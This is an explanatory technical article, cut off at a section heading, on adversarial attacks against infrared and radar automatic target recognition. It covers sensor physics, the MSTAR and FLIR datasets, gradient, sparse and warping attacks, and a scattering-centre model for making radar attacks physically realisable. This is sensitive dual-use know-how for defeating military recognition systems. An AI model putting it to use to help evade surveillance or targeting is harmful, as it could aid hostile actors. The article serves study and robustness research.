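# Adversarial examples against infrared and radar target recognition

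## How do thermal cameras and imaging radars see a target, and how does software recognise it?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds an object in sensor data and names its class. Given an image of a field, it might report a tank near the treeline and a truck on the road. Engineers used to build ATR from hand-written features and statistical models, but over the past decade they have mostly switched to deep neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network labels a large set of example images correctly.

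Someone can make these networks answer wrongly by altering an input, and the change can be too small for a human viewer to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They first studied such examples in ordinary photographs and later in two kinds of imagery that also work in the dark. Thermal infrared imaging records the heat radiation that objects emit and reflect. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines many echoes received by a moving radar into one detailed image of the ground, and it also works through cloud.

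The technical literature describes the military uses of this software only in broad terms. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists military reconnaissance and global surveillance among the applications of SAR recognition, alongside disaster assessment and emergency rescue. *AdvDyn* (2026) includes defence reconnaissance, autonomous navigation, and search and rescue among the uses of thermal detection. The reasons for automating recognition are clearer. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) says that a human analyst may need months of training and years of practice to tell military vehicles apart in radar images. The supply of images is also growing, and *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) counts 48 radar satellites in operation at ICEYE and seven at Capella Space as of June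 2025. These are researchers' accounts of what the technology is for, which are weaker evidence than procurement records or official statements. *SAIPAS* adds that many operational data sets are confidential, so the published attacks target substitute models that academics trained on public data.

### What a thermal camera records

Everything warmer than absolute zero gives off radiation. For objects near room temperature, most of it is infrared, peaking at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, roughly twenty times that of visible light. Thermal cameras detect either the mid-wave band (about 3 to 5 micrometres) or the long-wave band (about 8 to 14). Each pixel records a single number for the radiation arriving from one direction, so the image contains no colour information.

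That number mixes two things. One part is radiation that the surface emits, which depends on its temperature and on its emissivity (how well it radiates compared with an ideal radiator, from 0 to 1). The other part is radiation from the surroundings that the surface reflects. For an opaque surface the two trade off: what it does not emit well, it reflects. Skin and most clothing have an emissivity above 0.9, so a camera pointed at a person mostly measures the person. Bare polished metal may be down at 0.1, and a camera pointed at it mostly measures whatever the metal mirrors. Under a clear night sky, which is very cold in the infrared, a warm sheet of bare metal can look colder than the grass. (The sum of the two parts gives the "apparent temperature" that the camera would assign to the surface.)

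A printed pattern that confuses an ordinary camera may not show up in an infrared image, because differently coloured inks at the same temperature can radiate almost identically. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that hot or cold materials cannot directly reproduce attacks that rely on visible texture.

Thermal images also show little fine detail. Heat spreads sideways through a material, so a sharp boundary between warm and cold blurs within minutes, and the lens blurs detail further because thermal infrared has a longer wavelength than visible light. The sensors also have few pixels, typically 640 by 512 in the research data. With a 45-degree horizontal field of view, one pixel spans about 12 centimetres at a distance of 100 metres, so a standing person is about 14 pixels tall. At 500 metres the person is three pixels tall, which is too few to show a pattern on a jacket. A telephoto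 lens captures the same detail from farther away but has a narrower view.

Many cameras also stretch the contrast of each frame to fill the available range of greys, so the same person can appear light grey in one frame and white in the next, depending on what else is in view. Grey levels in a thermal image therefore usually don't correspond to fixed temperatures.

### How a radar builds an image from echoes

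A thermal camera detects radiation that reaches it from the scene, while a radar sends out a microwave pulse and records how strong the echo is and how long it took to return. The delay gives the distance to the target, which radar engineers call range.

A radar needs more than range to form an image, because its beam is wide. NASA's *Get to Know SAR* gives the example of a radar with a 10-centimetre wavelength and a 10-metre antenna. Its beam is about a hundredth of a radian wide, which covers 10 kilometres of ground from an altitude of 1,000 kilometres. Two buildings inside that beam at the same distance from the radar would merge.

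The radar can get finer detail along its flight path by using its own motion. As it flies past, it hits each point on the ground with many pulses. The distance to that point changes predictably from pulse to pulse, and so does the echo's phase, which is where in its wave cycle the echo arrives. A computer that knows the flight path can work out the sequence of phases a given point should produce, remove it from the echoes, and add them up. Echoes from that point then reinforce one another, while echoes from other points are out of step and largely cancel. Repeating this coherent summing for every point produces the image. The stretch of flight path acts as one long antenna, called the synthetic aperture. In NASA's example, it is 10 kilometres long and improves the theoretical resolution along the track from 10 kilometres to 5 metres. Radars that need still finer detail steer the beam to stay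 on one patch of ground for longer, which is known as spotlight mode.

In the direction away from the flight path, resolution depends on the pulse's bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in it. The smallest separation the radar can resolve is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth. Lemeire and colleagues use a bandwidth of 591 megahertz to model the best-known public vehicle data, which gives a resolution of about 25 centimetres.

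An imaging radar forms a picture in four steps. It sends a train of identical pulses, and the scene reflects each one slightly differently. The receiver measures the echoes and records them in a two-dimensional table, with time within a pulse along one side and position in the pulse train along the other. A focusing algorithm then turns the table into an image. The process is linear until the software discards the phase and keeps only the brightness, so before that point the contributions of separate objects add. An attack designer can therefore compute the echo of an extra piece of metal separately and add it to a recorded image that still has its phase, provided that pulses bouncing between the metal and the vehicle do not matter much.

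### Why the same vehicle looks different from every side

A SAR image of a tank has a grainy texture, a few very bright points, and a black patch behind the vehicle, so it does not look much like a tank.

The grain in a radar image is called speckle. Each pixel covers many small reflecting surfaces, such as stones, blades of grass or bolts, and the radar adds their echoes according to phase, so the echoes reinforce each other in some pixels and cancel in others. Most vehicle data use X-band, the frequency range around 10 gigahertz, where the wavelength is about 3 centimetres. Because the pulse travels out and back, moving one reflector 8 millimetres towards the radar is enough to switch its contribution from adding to subtracting. Unlike electronic noise, speckle repeats exactly if the acquisition conditions are identical, according to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, though in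 practice they never quite are.

The black patch is shadow, ground that the pulses could not reach because the vehicle blocked them. Its length depends on the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar looks down. A vehicle 2 metres high casts a radar shadow about 7.5 metres long at a depression angle of 15 degrees and 2 metres long at 45 degrees. Layover also distorts tall objects, making them appear to lean over their base towards the radar, according to *Image Interpretation*, a guide from the radar satellite operator Umbra. The top of a tree or mast is closer to the radar than its foot, so the echo from the top returns first and the image places the top nearer the radar. Liu and colleagues found that both effects hindered recognition. Shadows from buildings and roadside trees weakened the echoes of vehicles near a factory, and in woodland, layover from nearby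 trees added unrelated echoes.

Where metal plates meet at right angles, they form a corner reflector, which sends a radar pulse back towards its source and appears as a bright point in the image. Human-made objects have many such corners. A strong one can show up even if it is much smaller than a pixel, but Alaska Satellite Facility's *Common questions and answers about Synthetic Aperture Radar* says small point objects show up when they line up with the radar's look direction. According to Lemeire and colleagues, a reflector with three plates gives a strong return over only about a quarter of the compass. Some points therefore brighten and others disappear as the aspect angle changes (the azimuth and incidence from which the radar views the target). The target's shadow also changes shape. Some papers give depression instead of incidence. The two angles add up to 90 degrees, so a depression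 of 15 degrees is an incidence of 75.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how much accuracy a recogniser loses when the radar's depression angle changes, using images of 40 civilian vehicle types. Shaya trained a modern network on images from some angles and tested it at others, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Networks trained at one angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on unseen images from that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, accuracy averaged 57 per cent; at 30 degrees it was 39 per cent, and at 45 degrees 26 per cent. Guessing would give 2.5 per cent. Spreading the same number of images over more training angles did not help. A radar classifier can therefore fail badly with no attacker involved, so any claim that an attack works at an unfamiliar angle has to be judged against the classifier's accuracy at that angle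 without the attack.

### Finding an object and naming it

Recognition covers two tasks, detection and classification. A detector takes a whole scene and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and software then discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold. A classifier takes an image that already contains one object and returns one label. An attacker can hide a person from a detector by pushing the score of the correct box below the threshold. Attacking a classifier can make it label a tank as a truck, but the system still has the vehicle's location from an earlier step.

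Most thermal studies attack detectors and most SAR studies attack classifiers, and the public data go a long way towards explaining the split.

The data set for SAR is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the defence research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories produced in 1995 and 1996. It holds small X-band images, called chips, each with one vehicle near the middle. The ten classes are two tanks (T-62 and T-72), an infantry fighting vehicle (BMP-2), two armoured personnel carriers (BTR-60 and BTR-70), a scout car (BRDM-2), a self-propelled howitzer (2S1), an anti-aircraft gun (ZSU-23-4), a truck (ZIL-131) and a bulldozer (D7). Liu and colleagues give a resolution of 0.3 metres, while Lemeire and colleagues give the same figure for the pixel spacing on the ground, which is a different quantity. Under the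 standard protocol, researchers train on 3,671 chips taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Only three of the ten classes also have images at 30 and 45 degrees.

Current networks score about 99 per cent on that test, but some of that accuracy may come from recognising the background rather than the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every chip, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that was left. It still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. This is probably because of how the US teams collected the data. Lemeire and colleagues note that all the images of a class show the same physical scene from different angles, so the patch of ground beside the T-72 in training is also beside the T-72 in the test. Ramirez and colleagues also found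 that the images they used came from two collections, one at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama and one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with some vehicle types only in the first and the rest only in the second.

The vehicle is still a useful cue. Trained on the vehicle alone, Shaya's network reached 98.5 per cent. But a network trained on the full chip can use either the vehicle or the ground, and an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, suggests that it relies on the ground: removing the clutter from the test images cut their classifier's accuracy from 98 per cent to 33. An attack that alters the ground near an MSTAR vehicle may therefore be exploiting a weakness that comes from the data set and that a better-trained system would not have. Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR (194,324 images of 40 civilian vehicle types, in five kinds of terrain) to replace MSTAR,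 but they report that more than half of SAR recognition studies still rely on the old set. Accuracy on the new set also depends on the scene. Shaya's network reached 90.8 per cent when training and test images came from the same scenes, but a network trained on the two simplest scenes got 22.8 per cent in the other three.

Public thermal datasets, by contrast, show street scenes with boxes around the people and cars, which is what a detector needs. The most common is FLIR ADAS, which the camera maker Teledyne FLIR released for work on driver assistance. *DOD-SA* (2025) describes it as 14,452 pairs of thermal and visible images with three main classes, while *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) gives 9,711 thermal images in 15 categories, presumably because they refer to different releases. "A detector trained on FLIR" can therefore mean rather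 different detectors in different papers. KAIST, a pedestrian set from campus and city streets, has 95,328 pairs in its original form, though *YOLOv11-RGBT* (2025) uses a selection of about 11,200. LLVIP, also of pedestrians, has 15,488 pairs taken in low light at a higher resolution. According to *ThermEval* (2026), it does not record a temperature for each pixel, so a researcher cannot tell from it how much warmer or cooler a patch would need to be. For military purposes, the bigger gap is that all three sets show civilian streets, so they provide no direct evidence about armoured vehicles.

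### Adversarial examples and how to score them

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, give the standard definition. Take an image *x* and a trained network *f*. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that

$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The second condition caps the size of the change at ε. The subscript *p* sets the measure of size: the number of pixels changed (*p* = 0), the Euclidean distance between the two images (*p* = 2), or the largest change to any single pixel (*p* = ∞). An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong answer, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, which is harder to achieve.

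A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute directly which small pixel changes most degrade its performance. A black-box attacker, without the weights, can query the model many times and use its outputs to refine the attack, or build the attack on a substitute model (the surrogate) and rely on transfer, the tendency of an attack on one model to work on another. Transfer presumably matters most against military systems, because an adversary is unlikely to have the weights or be able to query the model freely.

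Attacks also differ in how much of the real world they include. A digital attack changes the pixels of a recorded image, so an attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the software. A simulated physical attack allows only changes that an object in the scene could cause, but tests them in a computer model of the sensor. A physical attack uses a real object and a real sensor. Researchers use these terms loosely. Ruan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, reserve "pseudo-physical" for attacks that add realistic-looking scattering to a finished image without passing it through the imaging process, while Lemeire and colleagues use "physical adversarial attack" for work they describe as simulated. The word "physical" in the title of a SAR paper therefore does not mean that anyone tested a real object.

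The usual score is the attack success rate, or fooling rate. Lemeire and colleagues define it, for an attack *A* on a model with predictions ŷ, as

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\#\{x:\ \hat y(x)=l\ \text{ and }\ \hat y(A(x))\neq l\}}{\#\{x:\ \hat y(x)=l\}}$$

where *l* is the true label of *x* and # counts images. If a classifier gets 990 out of 1,000 images right, and the attack makes it fail on 495 of those 990, the rate is 50 per cent. Images that the classifier got wrong anyway do not count.

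Not all papers use this definition. Ruan and colleagues report an "attack success rate" of 2.54 per cent for one network on unattacked images, where the definition above would give zero, so their figures evidently include the network's ordinary mistakes. Including these mistakes makes little difference for a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate, but would make a large difference for one that is 60 per cent accurate. The definition needs adapting for detectors, and thermal papers commonly report either the share of frames in which the detector misses the person or the fall in average precision, a summary of how many objects a detector finds and how many false alarms it raises.

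A physical pattern has one more problem to solve. The attacker tunes it on a computer against particular images, and in the field the camera will be closer, further off, tilted, or a little out of focus. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation. The attacker picks a set *T* of random changes that might plausibly happen and looks for the pattern that does best on average across them:

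$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label *y*. In practice the computer draws a few random transformations *t*, applies each to the altered image, averages the losses, slightly changes the pattern to raise that average, and repeats. Wang and colleagues collected ranges for these transformations from the literature, including rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, scaling from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original size, and shifts in brightness and contrast.

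This imitates reality fairly well for a flat patch in front of a camera, but not for radar. Rotating a SAR image does not produce the image that the radar would have recorded from a new direction, because the bright points would be different. The attacker has to recompute the echo for every viewing angle and average over those angles. Lemeire and colleagues did this in simulation. Reflector layouts optimised on views about 10 degrees apart in azimuth fooled the classifier on 69.1 per cent of images, but the rate fell to 37.0 per cent with views 90 degrees apart. Denser sampling takes more computing time, since each added view requires simulating another radar image. The method also protects a pattern only against the variation that its designer included in *T*.

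## How easily is a radar classifier fooled by changing pixels?

In published tests, radar classifiers are very easily fooled as long as the attacker can alter the image after the radar has recorded it. The strongest white-box attacks cut the accuracy of MSTAR classifiers from above 95 per cent to below 30, either by shifting every pixel a few grey levels or by changing fewer than eight pixels.

### Following the gradient

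When software trains a network, it computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels and move them so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

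$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel changes by exactly ε, up or down, whichever increases the network's error.

Take a toy classifier that sees four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and chooses between "tank" and "truck". It multiplies the pixels by the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2, adds up the results and subtracts 1 to get a score *z*. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns that score into the probability of "tank". For a tank image with pixels 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4,

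$$z = 2(0.6) - 1(0.3) + 3(0.5) - 2(0.4) - 1 = 0.6$$

which gives 65 per cent for "tank". The loss rises as *z* falls, so FGSM darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others. With ε = 0.1 the pixels become 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the score drops to −0.2, and the probability of "tank" drops to 45 per cent. The classifier now answers "truck".

The score fell by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes (2 + 1 + 3 + 2). That sum grows with the number of pixels, and a 128 by 128 radar chip has 16,384. If the average weight is only 0.01 in size and ε is 0.02, about five grey levels out of 255, the score can move by 3.3, enough to take a probability from 88 per cent to 22. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, and if all the weights were equally large, their typical effect would be 128 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is mainly that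 many tiny changes, all pushing the score the same way, add up to a large one. In their test on a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6 per cent to 99.

A deep network isn't a simple weighted sum, so its gradient is only a good guide close to the current image. The iterated attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), therefore takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

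$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y))\big)$$

where *S* is the set of allowed changes and Π moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients won't do much better than PGD. The images were handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

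FGSM and PGD both work on radar images. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on eight networks trained on MSTAR, with accuracies between 96.2 and 99.7 per cent on unaltered images. With full access to the weights, FGSM fooled the networks on 69.75 per cent of the images they had classified correctly and PGD on 72.95 per cent, leaving accuracy at roughly 30 and 27 per cent. The study's image-quality scores imply a typical change of about 2.7 per cent of the grey range, or seven levels out of 255.

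I would treat those figures as rough.

The single-step attack beat PGD on three of the eight networks. This should seldom happen if PGD runs for enough steps, so the PGD figure probably understates what a determined attacker could do. The accuracy before the attack may also be inflated, because Zhang and colleagues split MSTAR at random into training and test images. Shaya avoids random splits because views of one vehicle from neighbouring azimuths are near-duplicates, and a random split puts them in both sets.

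*An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* computed one fixed pattern to add to every image, without using the weights of the networks under attack. With changes of up to 16 grey levels out of 255, the pattern fooled eight networks on 64.6 per cent of images on average. The study also tested random noise at four strengths, which serves as a useful control. At the second-weakest strength, uniform noise fooled ShuffleNetV2 on 72.9 per cent of images, against 76.6 per cent for the computed pattern. The noise never fooled A-ConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, but the pattern did on 38.3 per cent of images. Almost any disturbance fools some of these networks, so a high fooling rate on them is little evidence that an attack is well designed.

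The pattern also shifted the networks' answers towards a few classes, chiefly BMP-2 and T-72. Six of the eight networks misclassified 99 or 100 out of 100 images of the 2S1 howitzer. The pattern was least effective at disguising the T-72, and seven of the eight networks misclassified at most 24 out of 100 images of it.

### Attacks designed for radar images

PGD needs a new series of gradient calculations for every image. For faster attacks, an attacker can train a second network, a generator, that outputs the change to an image in one pass, so gradients are needed only during training. Some versions add a third network that learns to distinguish altered images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic results. *TAN* (2023) trains its generator through a two-player game so that the altered images also fool models not used in training.

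Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fast sparse adversarial attack for synthetic aperture radar target recognition*, trained a generator to fool classifiers by changing as few pixels as possible. One branch sets how much each pixel would change, and another selects which pixels to change. The training loss penalises correct answers by the classifier, the overall size of the change, and the number of pixels changed. On MSTAR, with fewer than eight altered pixels per image, the accuracy of five networks fell from between 96.2 and 98.7 per cent to below 13 per cent. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 98.06 to 4.58 per cent. The paper labels this remaining accuracy "attack success rate", so a lower number means a stronger attack. Each altered image took under 0.0025 seconds to make. The few altered pixels may change a lot, however, because the method penalises large changes without setting a hard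 limit.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *General Sparse Adversarial Attack Method for SAR Images Based on Keypoints*, also pair a generator with a method for choosing positions. On both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, they report higher deception rates than earlier attacks. Theirs is one of the few attacks tested on data other than MSTAR.

Speckle also makes attacks harder, because a gradient computed on one image partly fits that image's grain, which will differ in the next acquisition. In the 2022 universal-pattern study, the pattern at its second-weakest strength fooled the eight networks on 62 per cent of images on average, but on only 47 per cent once the researchers applied multiplicative noise, the usual mathematical model of speckle. Additive noise barely lowered the rate (61 per cent). Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based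 on MI-FGSM*, apply random speckle to the image while they compute the attack, so that the change depends less on any one pattern of grain. Attacks using printed patches average over camera angles for the same reason.

Another approach changes the image's frequencies. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions. In *A Multi-Objective Optimization Method in the Frequency Domain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) alter just one of these patterns, which adds a faint texture to the whole picture. On altered images of the T-62 tank, the network VGG16 gave wrong labels with confidence above 90.39 per cent, A-ConvNet above 71.43 per cent and detectors of the YOLO family above 44.28 per cent. The altered images stayed more than 99 per cent similar to the originals. These confidence figures can't be compared with the figures above because they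 don't give the share of images fooled.

Zhang and colleagues propose SRAW, an attack that moves pixels around without adding anything to the image. It places nine control points in a 3 by 3 grid, with the middle one on the vehicle and the other eight on the ground. Shifting a point drags the nearby image with it, as if the picture were printed on a thin flexible sheet. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the points' positions, shifts them a little, and repeats, limiting the middle point more tightly than the rest. SRAW fooled the eight networks on 78.62 per cent of images on average, leaving accuracy at about 21 per cent. Its success rate ranged from 70.59 per cent on ConvNeXt to 85.94 per cent on Swin-T. Its images scored 0.57 on a common index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, against 0.51 for PGD.

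### What "imperceptible" means when few people can read the image

Papers on attacking photographs usually require that the changes be invisible to people. Radar papers use the same requirement, but it means less there because an untrained viewer already sees a SAR chip as grain with a few bright dots, and added grain looks much the same. The studies therefore rely on numerical measures, which can give conflicting results. Wan and colleagues' eight-pixel attack scores about 0.99 on structural similarity because it leaves almost every pixel unchanged, but a program that searches for isolated odd pixels might detect it sooner than a gentle warp. Another measure, LPIPS, compares images using a network's internal features and is fitted to people's judgements of photographs, so it may not match what a radar analyst would notice.

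A limit in grey levels is also hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on how the radar data were converted into a picture. If 255 levels cover 50 decibels on a logarithmic scale, a change of eight levels is about 1.6 decibels, or 44 per cent more echo power, for dark and bright pixels alike. On a linear scale, the same change is tiny compared with the value of a bright reflector but can exceed the value of a pixel in shadow.

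In *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR* (Journal of Radars, April 2026), Su, Quan and Cai (2025) used an object detector instead of a human viewer to judge whether altered images were noticeable. They divided the MSTAR images into one set for the attacker and another for the target's owner, and built an attack from several surrogate models and image transformations. When used only to mislead, the attack reduced average accuracy to 8.96 per cent. They then searched for settings where neither accuracy nor LPIPS could be lowered further without raising the other. They trained the detector, YOLOv10, to spot altered images and chose the setting at which it began to succeed. At that setting, the change was at most 0.031 of the grey range (about eight levels), LPIPS was 0.407, and accuracy was 28.81 per cent.

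The 28.81 per cent accuracy depends on the detector used to set the threshold, YOLOv10, as well as on the attack. When Su and colleagues used DETR instead, the threshold allowed a slightly larger change and accuracy fell to 25.19 per cent. With Faster R-CNN, the change could reach 0.045 and accuracy fell to 12.37 per cent. The study's LPIPS of 0.407 is also worse than the 0.344 that Zhang and colleagues measured for ordinary PGD, so "fidelity" in the study does not mean the change is invisible.

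### Why these classifiers are fragile

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect on any image classifier, but radar classifiers have further weaknesses. One is the small amount of training data. A widely used version of MSTAR has 2,747 training images, only 233 of which show the BMP-2, and each class is represented by a single physical vehicle. VGG11, one of the networks in the universal-pattern study, has 129 million weights to fit to these images. A network with so many weights and so little data can succeed by learning the quirks of one vehicle on one day. Network size alone doesn't predict fragility, though, since the small ShuffleNetV2 was among the easiest to fool.

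Another is that much of a vehicle's identity in a SAR image sits in a few bright points, which is presumably why changing eight pixels can be enough. Those points also shift with the viewing angle, so even a well-trained network has little stable evidence to fall back on. (Some attacks, such as *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), work directly with simulated versions of these points.)

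The most thoroughly tested weakness is reliance on clutter, the radar term for the ground around the target. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit fairly among contributors. They divided credit for the network's score for the correct class among three regions of the image (vehicle, shadow and clutter). To do this, they blanked out regions in every combination and recorded how much the score rose when clutter was restored. Clutter's share is based on a weighted average of these rises, with a weight of one third when clutter is the only region visible, one sixth each when it joins the vehicle alone or the shadow alone, and one third when it joins both. Across eight networks, clutter received between 27 and 50 per cent of the credit. For ConvNeXt-Tiny,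 it received 50 per cent and the vehicle 27 per cent.

Li and colleagues also looked for the cause of the networks' reliance on clutter. In MSTAR, the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness differs between classes but hardly changes between training and test images, so a network can use it to identify the class. When the team randomised the ratio, the networks relied less on clutter, but the larger ones still used the clutter's texture.

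Other researchers had found much earlier that classifiers rely on background clutter. Shaya traces the finding to work by Schumacher and colleagues in 2004 and 2005, and cites a later experiment by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent when they swapped the clutter in the test images. Shaya's own tests show that the problem persists in newer data. On ATRNet-STAR, with the vehicle blanked out, a network still chose correctly among 40 vehicle types 63.3 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. Relying on the background lowered accuracy in scenes absent from training, where a network trained on the vehicle alone scored eight points higher than one trained on whole chips. Pre-training on radar images did not help either. SARATR-X, which was pre-trained on about 180,000 SAR images, scored 79.2 per cent on MSTAR with the vehicle removed, about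 six points more than Shaya's main network, which was pre-trained on photographs.

The evidence is less consistent on whether clutter hurts accuracy within MSTAR itself. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) found that two networks became less accurate as the crop included more background, while Shaya's network was slightly more accurate on the whole chip than on the vehicle alone.

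Reliance on clutter should make a gradient attack easier, because it gives the attacker more pixels to work with. The median box around a vehicle in ATRNet-STAR covers 45 by 45 pixels, an eighth of the chip. If a network used only that box, changes to the rest of the chip would have no effect. But clutter can't fully explain how easily a network is fooled. Li and colleagues report nearly the same clutter share for A-ConvNet and ResNet50 (36 and 38 per cent), yet the universal pattern fooled A-ConvNet on 38 per cent of images and ResNet50 on 67 per cent. The SRAW results don't settle how much clutter matters either. The attack allows larger changes to the ground than to the vehicle, but its success generally rose when Zhang and colleagues loosened either limit. Running the same attacks on networks trained only on the vehicle would be a cleaner test.

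### What the attacker must be able to reach

*Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning* (Arun, Soni and Raj, 2026) reviews work from 2016 to 2025 and concludes that these systems "remain critically vulnerable". For the attacks in this section, that holds only if the attacker can alter the image between the radar and the classifier: in the processor that forms the image, on the link to the ground, or in the storage the classifier reads from. FGSM, PGD and SRAW also need the particular image to compute the change, and the change has to survive any later cropping or rescaling. An attacker can prepare a universal pattern in advance, without the particular image, but someone still has to add it to the data.

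An intruder with that much access could more simply delete the image or replace it with an old one of an empty field. Subtle pixel changes are useful mainly when the owner checks the images and would notice a cruder change. An opponent who controls only the vehicle and the ground around it has to change the pixels indirectly, by changing the echoes that the radar receives.

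## How can a pixel change be turned into something a radar would see?

Adding, moving or weakening things that reflect could not produce most of the patterns that gradient attacks compute.

One reason is that no object brightens a single pixel. Even an ideal point appears in the processed image as a small blob, with weaker ripples called side lobes extending along both axes. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, by Bowen Peng and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology, used imaging settings copied from MSTAR. At those settings, the smallest detail the radar can resolve covers about one and a half pixels in each direction, but 99 per cent of the energy from one added reflector was spread over about 50 pixels on average. No real object could therefore produce the eight isolated pixels of the sparse attack described earlier.

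Another problem is phase. Suppose the ground and an added piece of metal would each give a pixel an amplitude of 0.3 alone. Together they can give anything from 0 to 0.6, depending on how their echoes line up. FGSM and PGD treat the pixel as a number that can be raised or lowered freely, and they also brighten pixels in the radar shadow. Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) object in *SAR-AE-SFP* that attacks borrowed from photography don't link the altered pixels to the radar signal.

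### A formula for what a reflector can do

Designers need a description of the marks that real reflectors leave. Most use the attributed scattering centre model, which Gerry, Potter and colleagues published in 1999. It rests on an approximation that works when the wavelength is short compared with the object: the whole echo is close to the sum of separate echoes from a few places, such as a corner, an edge or a curved plate. Each place is a scattering centre, and its echo at frequency *f* and aspect angle φ is

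$$E(f,\phi)=A\left(\frac{jf}{f_c}\right)^{\alpha} e^{-j\frac{4\pi f}{c}(x\cos\phi+y\sin\phi)}\;\mathrm{sinc}\!\left(\frac{2\pi f}{c}L\sin(\phi-\bar\phi)\right)e^{-2\pi f\gamma\sin\phi}$$

where *f*<sub>c</sub> is the radar's centre frequency, *c* is the speed of light and sinc(*u*) is sin(*u*)/*u*. Seven numbers describe the centre. *A* is its strength, and *x* and *y* are its position along and across the radar's line of sight. The first exponential turns that position into a phase, which is how the processor later finds the right place for the echo. *L* is the length of the centre and φ̄ the direction it faces. The exponent α describes how the echo changes with frequency, and γ how the echo of a small centre changes with angle. Different shapes correspond to different values:

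| Shape | α | Length *L* | Mark in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three plates at right angles (trihedral) | 1 | 0 | point |
| Sphere | 0 | 0 | point |
| Tip of a corner | −1 | 0 | point |
| Two plates at right angles (dihedral) | 1 | above 0 | line |
| Cylinder | 0.5 | above 0 | line |
| Straight edge facing the radar | 0 | above 0 | line |

To get an image, a computer evaluates the formula over the radar's band of frequencies and the small range of angles it sweeps through. It then resamples the results onto a square grid, tapers the edges to reduce side lobes, and applies an inverse Fourier transform. Each step is differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient from the classifier's loss back to the seven numbers, just as PGD follows it back to the pixels.

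Under this model, an attacker using three scattering centres can adjust only 21 parameters, instead of the 7,744 pixels in an 88 by 88 chip. Some of these parameters have little effect. For example, changing α alters the echo by only about 3 per cent at the edges of the band that Peng and colleagues imitate, because the band is only 6 per cent as wide as its centre frequency. In their tests, changing α made no difference to the fooling rate.

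However, the formula describes only one image at a time. The simulated radar sweeps through about 3 degrees while it forms an image, and the parameters are of little use for predicting what the same object would return from 20 degrees further round. Even a small turn matters for long shapes, because the sinc term falls to zero when the object turns by roughly half a wavelength divided by its length, which is 0.9 degrees for a one-metre dihedral at X-band.

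### Adding bright points

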